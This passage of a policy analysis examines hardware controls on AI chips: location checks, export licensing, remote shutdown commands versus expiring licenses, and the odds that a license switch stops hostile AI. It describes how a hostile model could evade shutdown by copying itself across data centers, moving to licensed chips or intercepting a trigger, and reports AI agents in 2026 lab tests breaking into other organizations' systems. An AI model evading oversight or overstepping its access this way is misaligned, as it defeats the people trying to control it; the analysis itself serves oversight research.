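Chip companies have mostly made the opposite complaint. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full review of their feasibility before Congress legislated. They said the technology was untested at global scale, and that many data centers have no outside connection through which a chip could respond to a server. The act's supporters reply that nobody can test a system at global scale before deploying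 it, and that data centers without a connection could use on-site audits. They also cite Nvidia's statement that location verification in software is technically feasible. Nvidia's November announcement further weakens the feasibility objection.

The security objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could make American chips, and the systems that run on them, less secure. Supporters answer that the check would use existing attestation channels, run separately from customers' work and have no access to their data. That seems right for a simple timed reply, but new software that answers outside messages gives attackers another possible target, and the added risk depends on how well the manufacturer writes it. Companies also worry about losing foreign buyers,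 some of whom, notably in China, already suspect that American chips contain backdoors.

### Where a chip is, who has it and what it does

Avellar and Grunewald divide checks on exported chips into three kinds. *End-location* verification checks whether a chip is in an authorized place, *end-user* verification checks whether its buyer or renter is legitimate, and *end-use* verification checks whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. They also rate how reliably each method would catch a violation, based on their own judgment rather than tests.

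| Kind of check | Method | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| End location | Timed replies, on-site inspections, random requests to return a chip | High |
| End location | Video inspections and walkthroughs | Medium |
| End location | Shipping and export documents | Low |
| End user | Background checks on buyers, and audits of those checks | Medium |
| End use | Audits of how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer | Medium |
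| End use | Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business | Low |

All the highly rated methods check the chip's location. A chip can be in only one place, so a false claim about its location is fairly easy to test. For example, the Commerce Department could name a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to the nearest American embassy. A chip that has already left the country would probably not make it back in time.

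Even on-site inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes nonworking dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, set out to replace machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works, and suggest that attestation from a chip that is switched on is stronger confirmation than a serial number. A dummy server could not pass that test by signing a nonce unless the smugglers also had the keys from the missing chips.

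End-use checks come closest to what a chip is doing, but they mostly examine paperwork and totals. In an audit of computing supplied, the cloud provider multiplies each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed the customer actually used, the time in use and the number of chips. For 1,000 H100s at 40% of a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days, this gives

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 10^24 operations.

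Like the counters on the chip, this total doesn't show what the computing was for. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing, so a limit on the total could miss them. Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business might catch a biology laboratory with an implausible number of GPUs. But the comparison depends on what the customer declares, so, like the purpose stated on a license application, it can't reveal a danger the customer doesn't know about.

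A location check provides even less information about a hostile model, because the model can move while the chips stay in place. Sending a terabyte of weights to another data center over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. Afterward, every chip in both data centers would still respond to its landmark on time, provided both data centers were on the approved list.

Location records could still help in an emergency. A government that had to shut down many data centers would want to know where the chips were and who was running them. The June 2026 text would let Commerce keep such a record for exported chips. The record would be most useful for a general halt, or once investigators had identified the cluster running the hostile model. It would not cover the American data centers where leading companies train many of the most capable models.

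### Renting a chip in an approved building

A company can use a chip abroad without smuggling it. A developer in Beijing can rent chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check because they haven't moved. Avellar and Grunewald note that, as of July 2026, American export regulations did not directly cover cloud access. The Commerce Department could still impose limits as a condition of an export license, and Americans who helped train foreign models for weapons programs or military intelligence could need their own license.

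Commerce moved to close the gap in November 2026. On the 16th, it issued an interim rule on Chinese AI developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A week later, it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, to the Entity List of foreign companies subject to special export restrictions. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping provide restricted chips to China.

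The rule took effect on November 19. Some shipments to foreign data centers now need a license if the data center provides a significant amount of computing to firms based in China or certain other countries, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a license for chips that have already arrived if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

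The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it is not yet law. It would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of controlled chips by requiring a license for remote access where their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. CBS News reports that Nvidia says it is already carrying out the new rules on remote access and supports legislation to give them explicit authority in federal law.

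Both measures cover more than a chip's location, but the November rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A customer could hide that behind a front company in a third country, or split its work among several providers so that no single one supplied a significant amount. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The Remote Access Security Act is broader because it lets Commerce consider how a customer might use the chips. But a hostile model that rented computing through an American company's account would look to the provider like any other American customer, and a model running in its developer's own data center would not need to rent computing.

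## Remote shutdown commands: reaching the chip and guarding the channel

An authority can use a location record to find which building a chip is in, but the record can't stop the chip. Under a licensing scheme, the authority waits for the chip's permission to run out. A shutdown command could stop the chip within seconds. This requires a channel that can reach every chip at any moment and that only the authority can use.

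### From a list of chips to a halt

Ansari lists remote disablement as a mechanism of its own, but he describes it mostly as declining to renew a license. A true command would need some extra parts. Built from the same tools as the license designs, it could work like this:

1. The authority draws up a list of the device IDs of the chips it wants to stop.
2. For each chip, it writes a short message containing the device ID, an action (halt, slow down or resume) and a sequence number, and signs the message with its private key.
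3. The message travels to the data center, where software on the server that houses the chip passes it on.
4. The chip checks the signature and the device ID, and makes sure the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted.
5. The chip records the order in memory that survives a loss of power, then stops or slows down.
6. The chip sends back a signed confirmation.

The sequence number prevents an owner from replaying an old "resume" command to a chip that the authority has since stopped. The chip records the order in step 5 so that the owner can't undo the shutdown by switching the power off and on.

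A chip could carry out the order almost instantly. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated several ways to slow an Nvidia A100 while it runs. They expect the signature check to cause most of the delay on the chip. Switching takes one clock cycle, and the chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, or about 47 microseconds at 1.7 GHz.

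This method restricts the chip's memory system and leaves its arithmetic circuits alone. In one test, the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, was made eight times slower to respond. This cut performance by 80% when a model was writing an answer but had almost no effect when it was reading a prompt. Shrinking the cache had roughly the opposite effect. An authority could therefore choose which kind of computing to slow, but a harmless chatbot and a hostile one would slow down equally. A model that normally writes 50 words a second would still write 10 after an 80% cut, so the slowdown would mainly give people time to investigate.

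### Connected and isolated chips

An AI chip has no internet connection of its own, so messages reach it through servers and networks that the owner runs. CSIS points out that many data centers have firewalls or no outside connection at all. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that an expiring license is the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner could block any signal telling the chip to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also uses expiry, on the grounds that there is no dependable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

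Suppose an authority decides at noon on Monday to stop a chip. If the chip uses licenses, assume that each lasts seven days, the current one started at noon the previous Friday, and the owner has none in reserve.

| Time | Command, connected chip | Command, isolated chip | License, connected chip | License, isolated chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | Stops within seconds | Runs, because the command never arrives | Runs | Runs |
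| Friday, noon | Off | Runs | Stops | Stops |
| A month later | Off | Runs | Off | Off |

Suppose the authority has no reason to stop the owner's chips, but a storm cuts the data center's connection on Monday. A chip that stops only on command keeps working, while the licensed chip stops when its license expires on Friday unless the owner can get a new one some other way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise notes that a renewal can be physically delivered.

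The two schemes also fail in opposite ways if the authority's private key is stolen or destroyed. A thief with the license key could keep any chip running. If an attacker destroyed every copy of that key, all the licensed chips would eventually stop for good, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several places. A thief with the command key could stop any chip, and destroying every copy of it would leave the authority unable to stop any.

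A chip could have both mechanisms. In the example above, it would stop on Monday if it was connected and on Friday if it wasn't. But its owner would then have to worry about both missed renewals and false commands.

A remote shutdown command helps most when owners are willing but slow, or when there are too many data centers to call. It adds little when an owner would shut down his machines after a phone call, and an owner who wants to defy the authority can block it by unplugging a cable. The command could also help if a hostile model had taken over an honest owner's software, but the model might then control the server that has to relay the command. Ma and Forzani warn that in this case the model may try to intercept or block a trigger from outside.

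Cutting the power requires access to the power supply but no message to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes unplugging a data center from both its main and backup supplies, which outsiders could confirm from its power draw. This also stops any other important computing in the building, so the paper recommends keeping such work away from the AI chips. The operator could instead unplug only the AI servers and let cameras or inspectors confirm it.

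### Who writes the list

The chip carries out a command if the message contains its device ID and a valid signature. It doesn't check anything about the model it is running. Petrie and colleagues call licenses that an authority can withhold "discretionary", meaning that the authority can target a particular device or owner for conduct that the chip can't detect. The term applies equally well to direct commands.

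Remote shutdown commands let the authority act on evidence from any source, including a whistleblower or a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Suppose investigators trace a hostile model to 64 chips in a cluster of 10,000. The authority can list those 64 and leave the other 9,936 running, which is far more precise than refusing licenses to everybody. But this precision depends entirely on the investigation, because the command would shut down the wrong 64 chips just as promptly if investigators identified those instead.

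The list can also go out of date quickly, because a model can copy itself to another data center within minutes. The confirmations help only a little, because a missing one might mean that somebody blocked the command or that the chip was switched off. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at the same time.

### What happened to Viasat's modems

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could use a mechanism for disabling chips to shut the chips down, and that older chips might still have a flaw after it was fixed in newer ones. Something similar happened to a satellite internet service on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

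The service provided broadband in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders entered the trusted management part of the network through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside. They then sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to get online. Starting at about 4:15 a.m. UTC, large numbers of modems across much of Europe went offline over roughly 45 minutes.

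The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, an account of a conference talk by Viasat and the U.S. National Security Agency, reports that the attack knocked 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline and that thousands never came back online. Viasat found no physical damage and said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within five weeks because that was the fastest fix for many customers. The attack also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Viasat's security chief said the company hadn't known that a large wind farm depended on the service. American and European officials attributed the attack to Russia in May 2022.

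In 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal software update process, but The Record describes them reaching a server that delivered updates and using it to send destructive software. In both accounts, the attackers disabled the modems through systems meant for managing those modems.

If shutdown commands had to be signed, an intruder who had only reached the network couldn't forge one. He would have to steal the signing key or take over the signing system, and then the chips would accept his commands. To protect license keys, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends storing them in dedicated security hardware, requiring several independent parties to cooperate in using them, and giving different batches of chips different keys. An authority could protect command keys the same way. But every extra party that had to approve a command would slow down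 an emergency shutdown, and speed is the main reason to prefer a command.

Expiry is safer here because it takes effect slowly. Suppose all the chips had 6.8-day licenses with evenly spread renewal dates, and an attacker knocked out the authority's license servers. Fewer than 0.5% of the chips would stop in the first 45 minutes. About 15% would stop within a day, so owners would soon notice, but the authority would have more than three days to restore the servers before half the chips stopped.

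Designers can also limit the damage a false command could do. Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed enclosure that wipes the chip's secret keys if someone tampers with the enclosure, and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. They keep this system separate from the processor that handles outside messages so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### Nvidia, Beijing and the case for a switch

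On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. It also cited a claim, which it attributed to American AI experts, that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors through which anyone could remotely access or control them (Fortune, 2025).

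The regulator may have confused what Nvidia's chips did with what researchers thought they could be made to do. Petrie had argued in 2024 that a firmware update could probably add licensing to the H100.

The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both governments in a post published in English and Chinese. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that building such controls into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and create a single point of failure. It compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access feature the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

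The post also lists equipment that contains Nvidia processors, such as CT scanners and air-traffic radar. Much of this equipment would probably fall outside the proposals, which mostly concern chips for AI data centers. Still, the wind farm in the Viasat case suggests that an authority wouldn't always know what depended on a chip it was about to stop.

Nvidia treats secret access and a publicly known off-switch as nearly the same thing. Supporters of hardware controls have good answers on secrecy but weaker ones on the off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund agrees with Nvidia in opposing kill switches and defends only location checks, which it says could run in transparent software that the owner controls. It quotes Nvidia's statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. Nvidia later introduced a service along these lines, Fleet Intelligence,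 which it announced as optional and installed by customers themselves. The service uses an open-source program on the customer's server that outsiders can audit. This defense doesn't work for a shutdown command, because an owner who controlled the software could refuse to let it stop his chips.

Petrie and colleagues defend an off-switch that works through expiring licenses. Their design would be fully open source so that rival governments could examine it, and a license could require signatures from most of the governments in a group. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that auditors could take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. The open design and the inspections could show a Chinese buyer that a chip had no hidden switch, but they wouldn't reassure him about the published one unless his own government had a say in its use.

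Another of their proposals would always allow some basic computing, such as work on small clusters, even without a valid license. This would limit the harm from a mistake or an attack, but it could also leave a hostile model running, since a single copy may need only a few dozen chips.

In April 2026, Ansari rated remote disablement "requires R&D" on technical grounds and "speculative", the lowest of his four levels, on political grounds. He expects many states to reject a system that gives one authority such leverage over them, and says proposals to require agreement among several countries lack detailed designs. Even friendly countries have had similar worries about American weapons. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland dropped or reconsidered purchases of the F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about American control through its software. Ma and Forzani's July 2026 paper provides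 some of the missing engineering, but only in simulation, and it leaves open who would send the command and how it would reach the chip.

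## How well authorization separates hostile from harmless systems

A license check stops any chip that lacks a license, and an authority can do the same by sending a shutdown command to every unauthorized chip it knows of. How well this works against hostile AI depends on how often hostile systems run on unauthorized chips and how often harmless ones do. Nobody seems to have measured either rate, but simple arithmetic shows what they would have to be for this to work well.

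### Four cases and two rates

An AI system is either hostile or harmless, and its chips are either authorized or not. A switch that disables every unauthorized chip therefore has four possible outcomes:

| | Unauthorized chips | Authorized chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile system | Stops, as intended | Keeps running (a *missed hostile system*) |
| Harmless system | Stops (a *wrongful disablement*) | Keeps running, as intended |

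The *catch rate* is the share of hostile systems that run on unauthorized chips. In probability notation, where P(A | B) means the share of B cases that are also A,

*c* = P(unauthorized | hostile).

The *wrongful-disablement rate* is the same share for harmless systems:

*w* = P(unauthorized | harmless).

The ratio *c* ÷ *w* measures how strongly authorization separates hostile from harmless systems. If the ratio is 1, a missing license gives no information about hostility. If it is below 1, a missing license is a sign that a system is harmless.

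Before stopping a chip, an authority would want to know how likely it is that the system on it is hostile. That also depends on *h*, the share of all systems that are hostile. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives

P(hostile | unauthorized) = *ch* ÷ [*ch* + *w*(1 − *h*)].

The top of the fraction is the number of hostile systems the switch stops, and the bottom is the number of all systems it stops. When hostile systems are rare, most of the systems it stops are harmless, even if *w* is small.

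The catch rate is also an upper limit, since some unauthorized chips would have no working license check. Chips already in use might never get one, and a foreign manufacturer might refuse to install one.

### Ten thousand clusters

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10,000 clusters, each a group of chips running one AI system, and 20 of them host hostile systems. Five of those 20 use unlicensed chips. The other 9,980 clusters are harmless, but 5% of them are also unlicensed, perhaps because of late paperwork or a purchase from an unapproved reseller. Every chip has a working license check.

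The catch rate is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%, the wrongful-disablement rate is 5%, and the ratio is 5. The switch stops 5 hostile clusters and 499 harmless ones, so the share of stopped clusters that are hostile is

5 ÷ (5 + 499) ≈ 1%.

In this case, a missing license raises the chance that a cluster is hostile from 0.2% to 1%. But the switch stops about 100 harmless clusters for each hostile one, and 15 of the 20 hostile systems keep running.

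The result changes a great deal with where the hostile systems are:

| Situation | Hostile stopped | Hostile missed | Harmless stopped | Hostile share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 15 | 499 | 1.0% |
| All hostile systems on unlicensed chips | 20 | 0 | 499 | 3.9% |
| All hostile systems on licensed chips | 0 | 20 | 499 | 0% |
| General halt, with no licenses for anyone | 20 | 0 | 9,980 | 0.2% |

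Even in the second row, the best case for the switch, 96% of the clusters it stops are harmless. In the last row, *c* and *w* are both 100%. The authority is no longer trying to distinguish hostile clusters from harmless ones, so the hostile share of the stopped clusters is the same as in the whole population.

Better administration could reduce the mistakes. If the authority cut the number of unlicensed harmless clusters in the original example from 499 to 5, half of the clusters it stopped would be hostile. That would require a wrongful-disablement rate of 0.05%, and the 15 hostile systems on licensed chips would still be running.

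### Who would be on unlicensed chips

There are some good reasons to expect hostile AI systems to run on unlicensed hardware more often than harmless ones do. Someone who has stolen a model's weights would want to avoid a license application that asks for their name, their location and the purpose of the computing. So would a developer who wants to train a dangerous model without supervision. That developer may also do less testing, so the model could turn out hostile unintentionally.

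Developers may already have trained some highly capable models on unauthorized chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. American officials had already said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using Blackwells.

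However, this is evidence about capability, not hostility. It may not show that the chips were unauthorized either, since a pattern in the weights could reveal the type of chip but not its location. Until November 2026, American rules did not clearly prohibit a Chinese company from renting Blackwells in another country. Because the weights are public, anyone can now run these models on licensed chips, and a license check would not reveal whether the models were trained on smuggled ones.

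A hostile AI could also run on authorized chips. The most capable models come mainly from large companies that any authority would license, and a developer that didn't know its model was misaligned would have no reason to avoid licensed chips. The AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 ran on authorized hardware.

These two arguments can both be right. The first is mostly about how risky an average unlicensed cluster is, and the second is about where most of the hostile systems are. In the original example, about 1% of unlicensed clusters are hostile, compared with 0.16% of licensed ones (15 of 9,496). An unlicensed cluster is therefore about six times as likely to be hostile, but three quarters of the hostile systems are on licensed chips because there are so many more licensed clusters. Proving that smuggled chips are unusually dangerous would not show that a switch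 aimed at them would catch most hostile AI.

Counting clusters probably also overstates how well the switch works. Suppose the five unlicensed hostile clusters have 1,000 chips each and the 15 licensed ones have 20,000 each. The switch still disables 25% of the hostile clusters, but only 5,000 of the 305,000 chips that hostile systems are using, or 1.6%. Chip count is an imperfect measure of danger, since a small cluster could do serious harm. But the systems with the most chips can run the most copies or the largest models, and they are also the most likely to have licenses.

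### When the target can change chips

All of these figures describe a fixed distribution of hostile and harmless systems across licensed and unlicensed chips, and introducing the switch would change that distribution. A thief with stolen weights has no particular reason to prefer licensed chips now, but would have one once unlicensed chips started to shut down. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control.

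Let *m* be the fraction of hostile systems on unlicensed chips that move to licensed ones. The catch rate falls from *c* to *c*(1 − *m*), and the ratio reaches 1 when

*m* = 1 − *w* ÷ *c*.

In the example, this is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. Once four of the five hostile systems have moved, a missing license gives the authority no evidence about whether a system is hostile. If the fifth moves too, every unlicensed cluster is harmless, and the switch stops 499 innocent owners and no hostile systems.

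The correlation between authorization and harmlessness can disappear even if no hostile system plans ahead. Suppose a hostile model copies itself to several data centers without considering licenses. The switch stops only the copies on unlicensed chips, so every surviving copy is on a licensed chip. The more often the model copies itself and the authority stops unlicensed chips, the more the surviving copies concentrate on licensed chips, which the switch doesn't stop.

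Copies also mean that the catch rate for clusters can be much higher than the chance of getting rid of a model. If a model has *k* copies, and each has an independent chance *c* of being on unauthorized chips, the switch stops them all with probability *c*^*k*. Even with a catch rate of 90% and only ten copies, this is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

The copies would not really be independent. If all ten were in one smuggler's warehouse, the chance would be closer to 90%. But a model trying to survive would presumably avoid putting all its copies in one place.

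Supporters of licensing reasonably reply that driving hostile systems onto licensed hardware is an achievement in itself. A thief who rents from a legitimate provider has to give a name and a means of payment. He leaves records, and the provider may notice something odd and cut him off. These obstacles make theft and misuse harder, but they only stop a hostile model if somebody looks at the right evidence. Under the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access, exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), those checks should cover whether anyone in China or certain other countries owns or controls the customer. Requiring safety tests for a license would be more useful for identifying hostile models than checking who owns the customer.

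Harmless owners would adapt too, and after a few shutdowns most of them would renew their authorization on time. If the wrongful-disablement rate fell from 5% to 1%, the switch would stop about 100 harmless clusters instead of 499, though it would not catch any additional hostile ones.

### When authorization is enough

If the authority already knows whom it wants to stop, it doesn't have to infer anything about an AI system from a missing license. For example, a government can refuse licenses to a company that has been buying smuggled chips, whatever model the company runs. The company may try to get around this with a front company, a familiar problem in sanctions enforcement. The authority also doesn't need the inference once investigators have traced a hostile model to a particular cluster, at least until the model moves.

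Authorization is also enough when the authority wants to stop everyone. A general halt catches all 20 hostile systems in the example because it doesn't try to pick them out. The difficulty is the price. If the harms simply add up, a halt is worth it when the average hostile cluster would do more than

9,980 ÷ 20 = 499

times as much damage as stopping a harmless one. By the same reasoning, the selective switch in the original example breaks even at 499 ÷ 5, or about 100 times, which looks like a much better bargain.

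But that comparison assumes that stopping a quarter of the hostile systems prevents a quarter of the harm. This may be roughly true of 20 criminals each running a separate fraud scheme, but it would be badly wrong for 20 copies of one model, any of which could carry out the same attack or make more copies. Stopping five of them would prevent very little, and the general halt might be the only version that does more good than harm. So the switch is weakest when the authority knows that something is wrong, doesn't know which system is responsible, and isn't willing to stop them all.

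### Friend, foe or a broken transponder

Air forces have faced a similar problem for decades, because radar can show that an aircraft is approaching without showing whose it is. Many aircraft therefore carry *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which answers automatically when a ground station or another aircraft sends it a signal. This exchange resembles an authority's check on a chip. Encrypted versions prevent an enemy from making up the right answer.

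A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because friendly equipment can fail. Suppose 1 in 1,000 radar tracks is an enemy, no enemy can give a valid reply, and 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 enemies and 999 friends would be silent, so a crew that fired at every silent track would be firing at an enemy only 9% of the time. This would happen even though silence is 100 times as common among enemies as among friends, which is 20 times the ratio for the chips.

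Something similar happened early in the Iraq war. On March 23, 2003, a U.S. Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what an RAF board of inquiry found.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired, following its rules for self-defense.

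Two separate ways of identifying the Tornado had failed. Its encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and certain power failures would not have set off a cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the system had answered any signal during the mission. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, which the board thought might have made the code harder to get. The board concluded that a reply on the encrypted system would have prevented the shootdown.

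The Patriot system used the target's flight path as well as its silence to classify it. The Tornado had just started to descend toward its base in a way that fit the system's description of an anti-radiation missile. That description was very broad because it covered many types of missile from around the world, and the board thought it should have been limited to the known Iraqi threat. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

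A switch that checks only licenses has less information than the Patriot crew had. It can detect a missing license, just as the crew could detect a missing IFF reply, but it has no equivalent of the flight path and so lacks even poor evidence about what the system is doing. Its mistakes are usually easier to reverse, because an owner can restart a chip. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF test with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Chip owners could benefit from similar measures, perhaps a trial renewal several days before the license expires and an alert if it fails.

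A valid reply also proves less for a chip than for an aircraft. A friendly aircraft normally has a friendly crew, so identifying the aircraft is also good evidence about the people who control it. A licensed chip gives a valid reply whatever model it is running, much as a hijacked airliner's transponder can keep transmitting the airline's code.

### The changing status of the H20 and H200

The meaning of an IFF reply stays the same from month to month, but authorization depends on policy, which can change quickly for reasons unrelated to any AI model. The recent history of American export licenses for two Nvidia chips is an example. These licenses don't switch chips on or off, but an authority that issued operating licenses for exported chips would probably follow the same decisions.

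At the start of 2025, Nvidia could export its H20 chip to China without a license. On April 9, the U.S. government told the company that it now needed one. Nvidia (2025) said in a regulatory filing that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future." The company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The requirement stayed in place, but according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the government began reviewing license applications in late July. By August 27, some Chinese customers had licenses, though Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) says officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales.

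The Commerce Department at first applied a "presumption of denial" to the more powerful H200, meaning that it would normally reject applications to sell the chip to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra legal summary, 2026). A new policy of reviewing applications case by case took effect on January 15, 2026. The first licenses followed in February, for small amounts, according to Nvidia's quarterly report. By May, the department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, 2026).

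By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In July, a US Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under Chinese import licenses (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China, but gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

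The chips themselves did not change during this period, but their export status did:

| Date | H20 for a Chinese buyer | H200 for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | No American license needed | American license normally refused |
| May 2025 | License needed, none granted yet | Normally refused |
| September 2025 | Licensed for some buyers | Normally refused |
| March 2026 | Licensed for some buyers | Licensed for some buyers, with Chinese permission uncertain |
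| Late November 2026 | Nvidia not shipping | Nvidia not shipping |

Exporting an H20 to China was lawful on April 8, 2025, but two days later exporting an identical chip required a license. Authorization for the H200s in Hong Kong also differed between the two governments. The United States had approved sales to ten companies, while China was holding back most of the imports.

The conditions for an H200 license are sensible for protecting American supply and limiting China's computing power, but none of them would help an official decide whether a model was hostile. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, sets them out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The seller must certify that American customers won't face delays, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what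 American customers have received. An independent laboratory must test the chips, but only to confirm specifications such as speed and memory bandwidth. The buyer must also screen its customers to keep out unauthorized ones, which is a check on people and companies.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 can change whether the use of a chip is authorized even if the chip never moves. It applies when a data center supplies a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. At roughly 15,800 units per H200, the threshold is about 760 chips. If a data center in Norway rented 1,000 H200s to a Norwegian startup, and a Chinese company then bought the startup, the operator would need American permission to keep renting the same chips to the startup. The Bureau had previously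 advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale.

The rule also added license requirements for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. Identical shipments to two companies in Kuala Lumpur could therefore have different license requirements because the companies have different owners.

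The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders agreed in December to include in the defense bill, would change the rules again by blocking sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Eastland reported. Being able to change the rules is useful because an authority that learned of a dangerous kind of model could tighten them quickly. But changes made for trade or diplomatic reasons would also alter the switch's error rates. If a new export rule took authorization away from 300 of the harmless clusters in the invented example, the switch would stop 799 harmless clusters and the same 5 hostile ones. The hostile share of the clusters it stopped would fall from 1% to 0.6%, even though every cluster was still running the same model.

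## Hostile behavior on authorized chips: the incidents of 2026

In the invented example, 15 of the 20 hostile systems ran on licensed chips. Events in 2026 give some idea of how realistic that is. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents in their own tests had broken into other organizations' computers. (An agent is a model that can carry out many steps on its own using tools such as a command line.) In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Any licensing authority would almost certainly have approved OpenAI's chips.

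### The attack on Hugging Face

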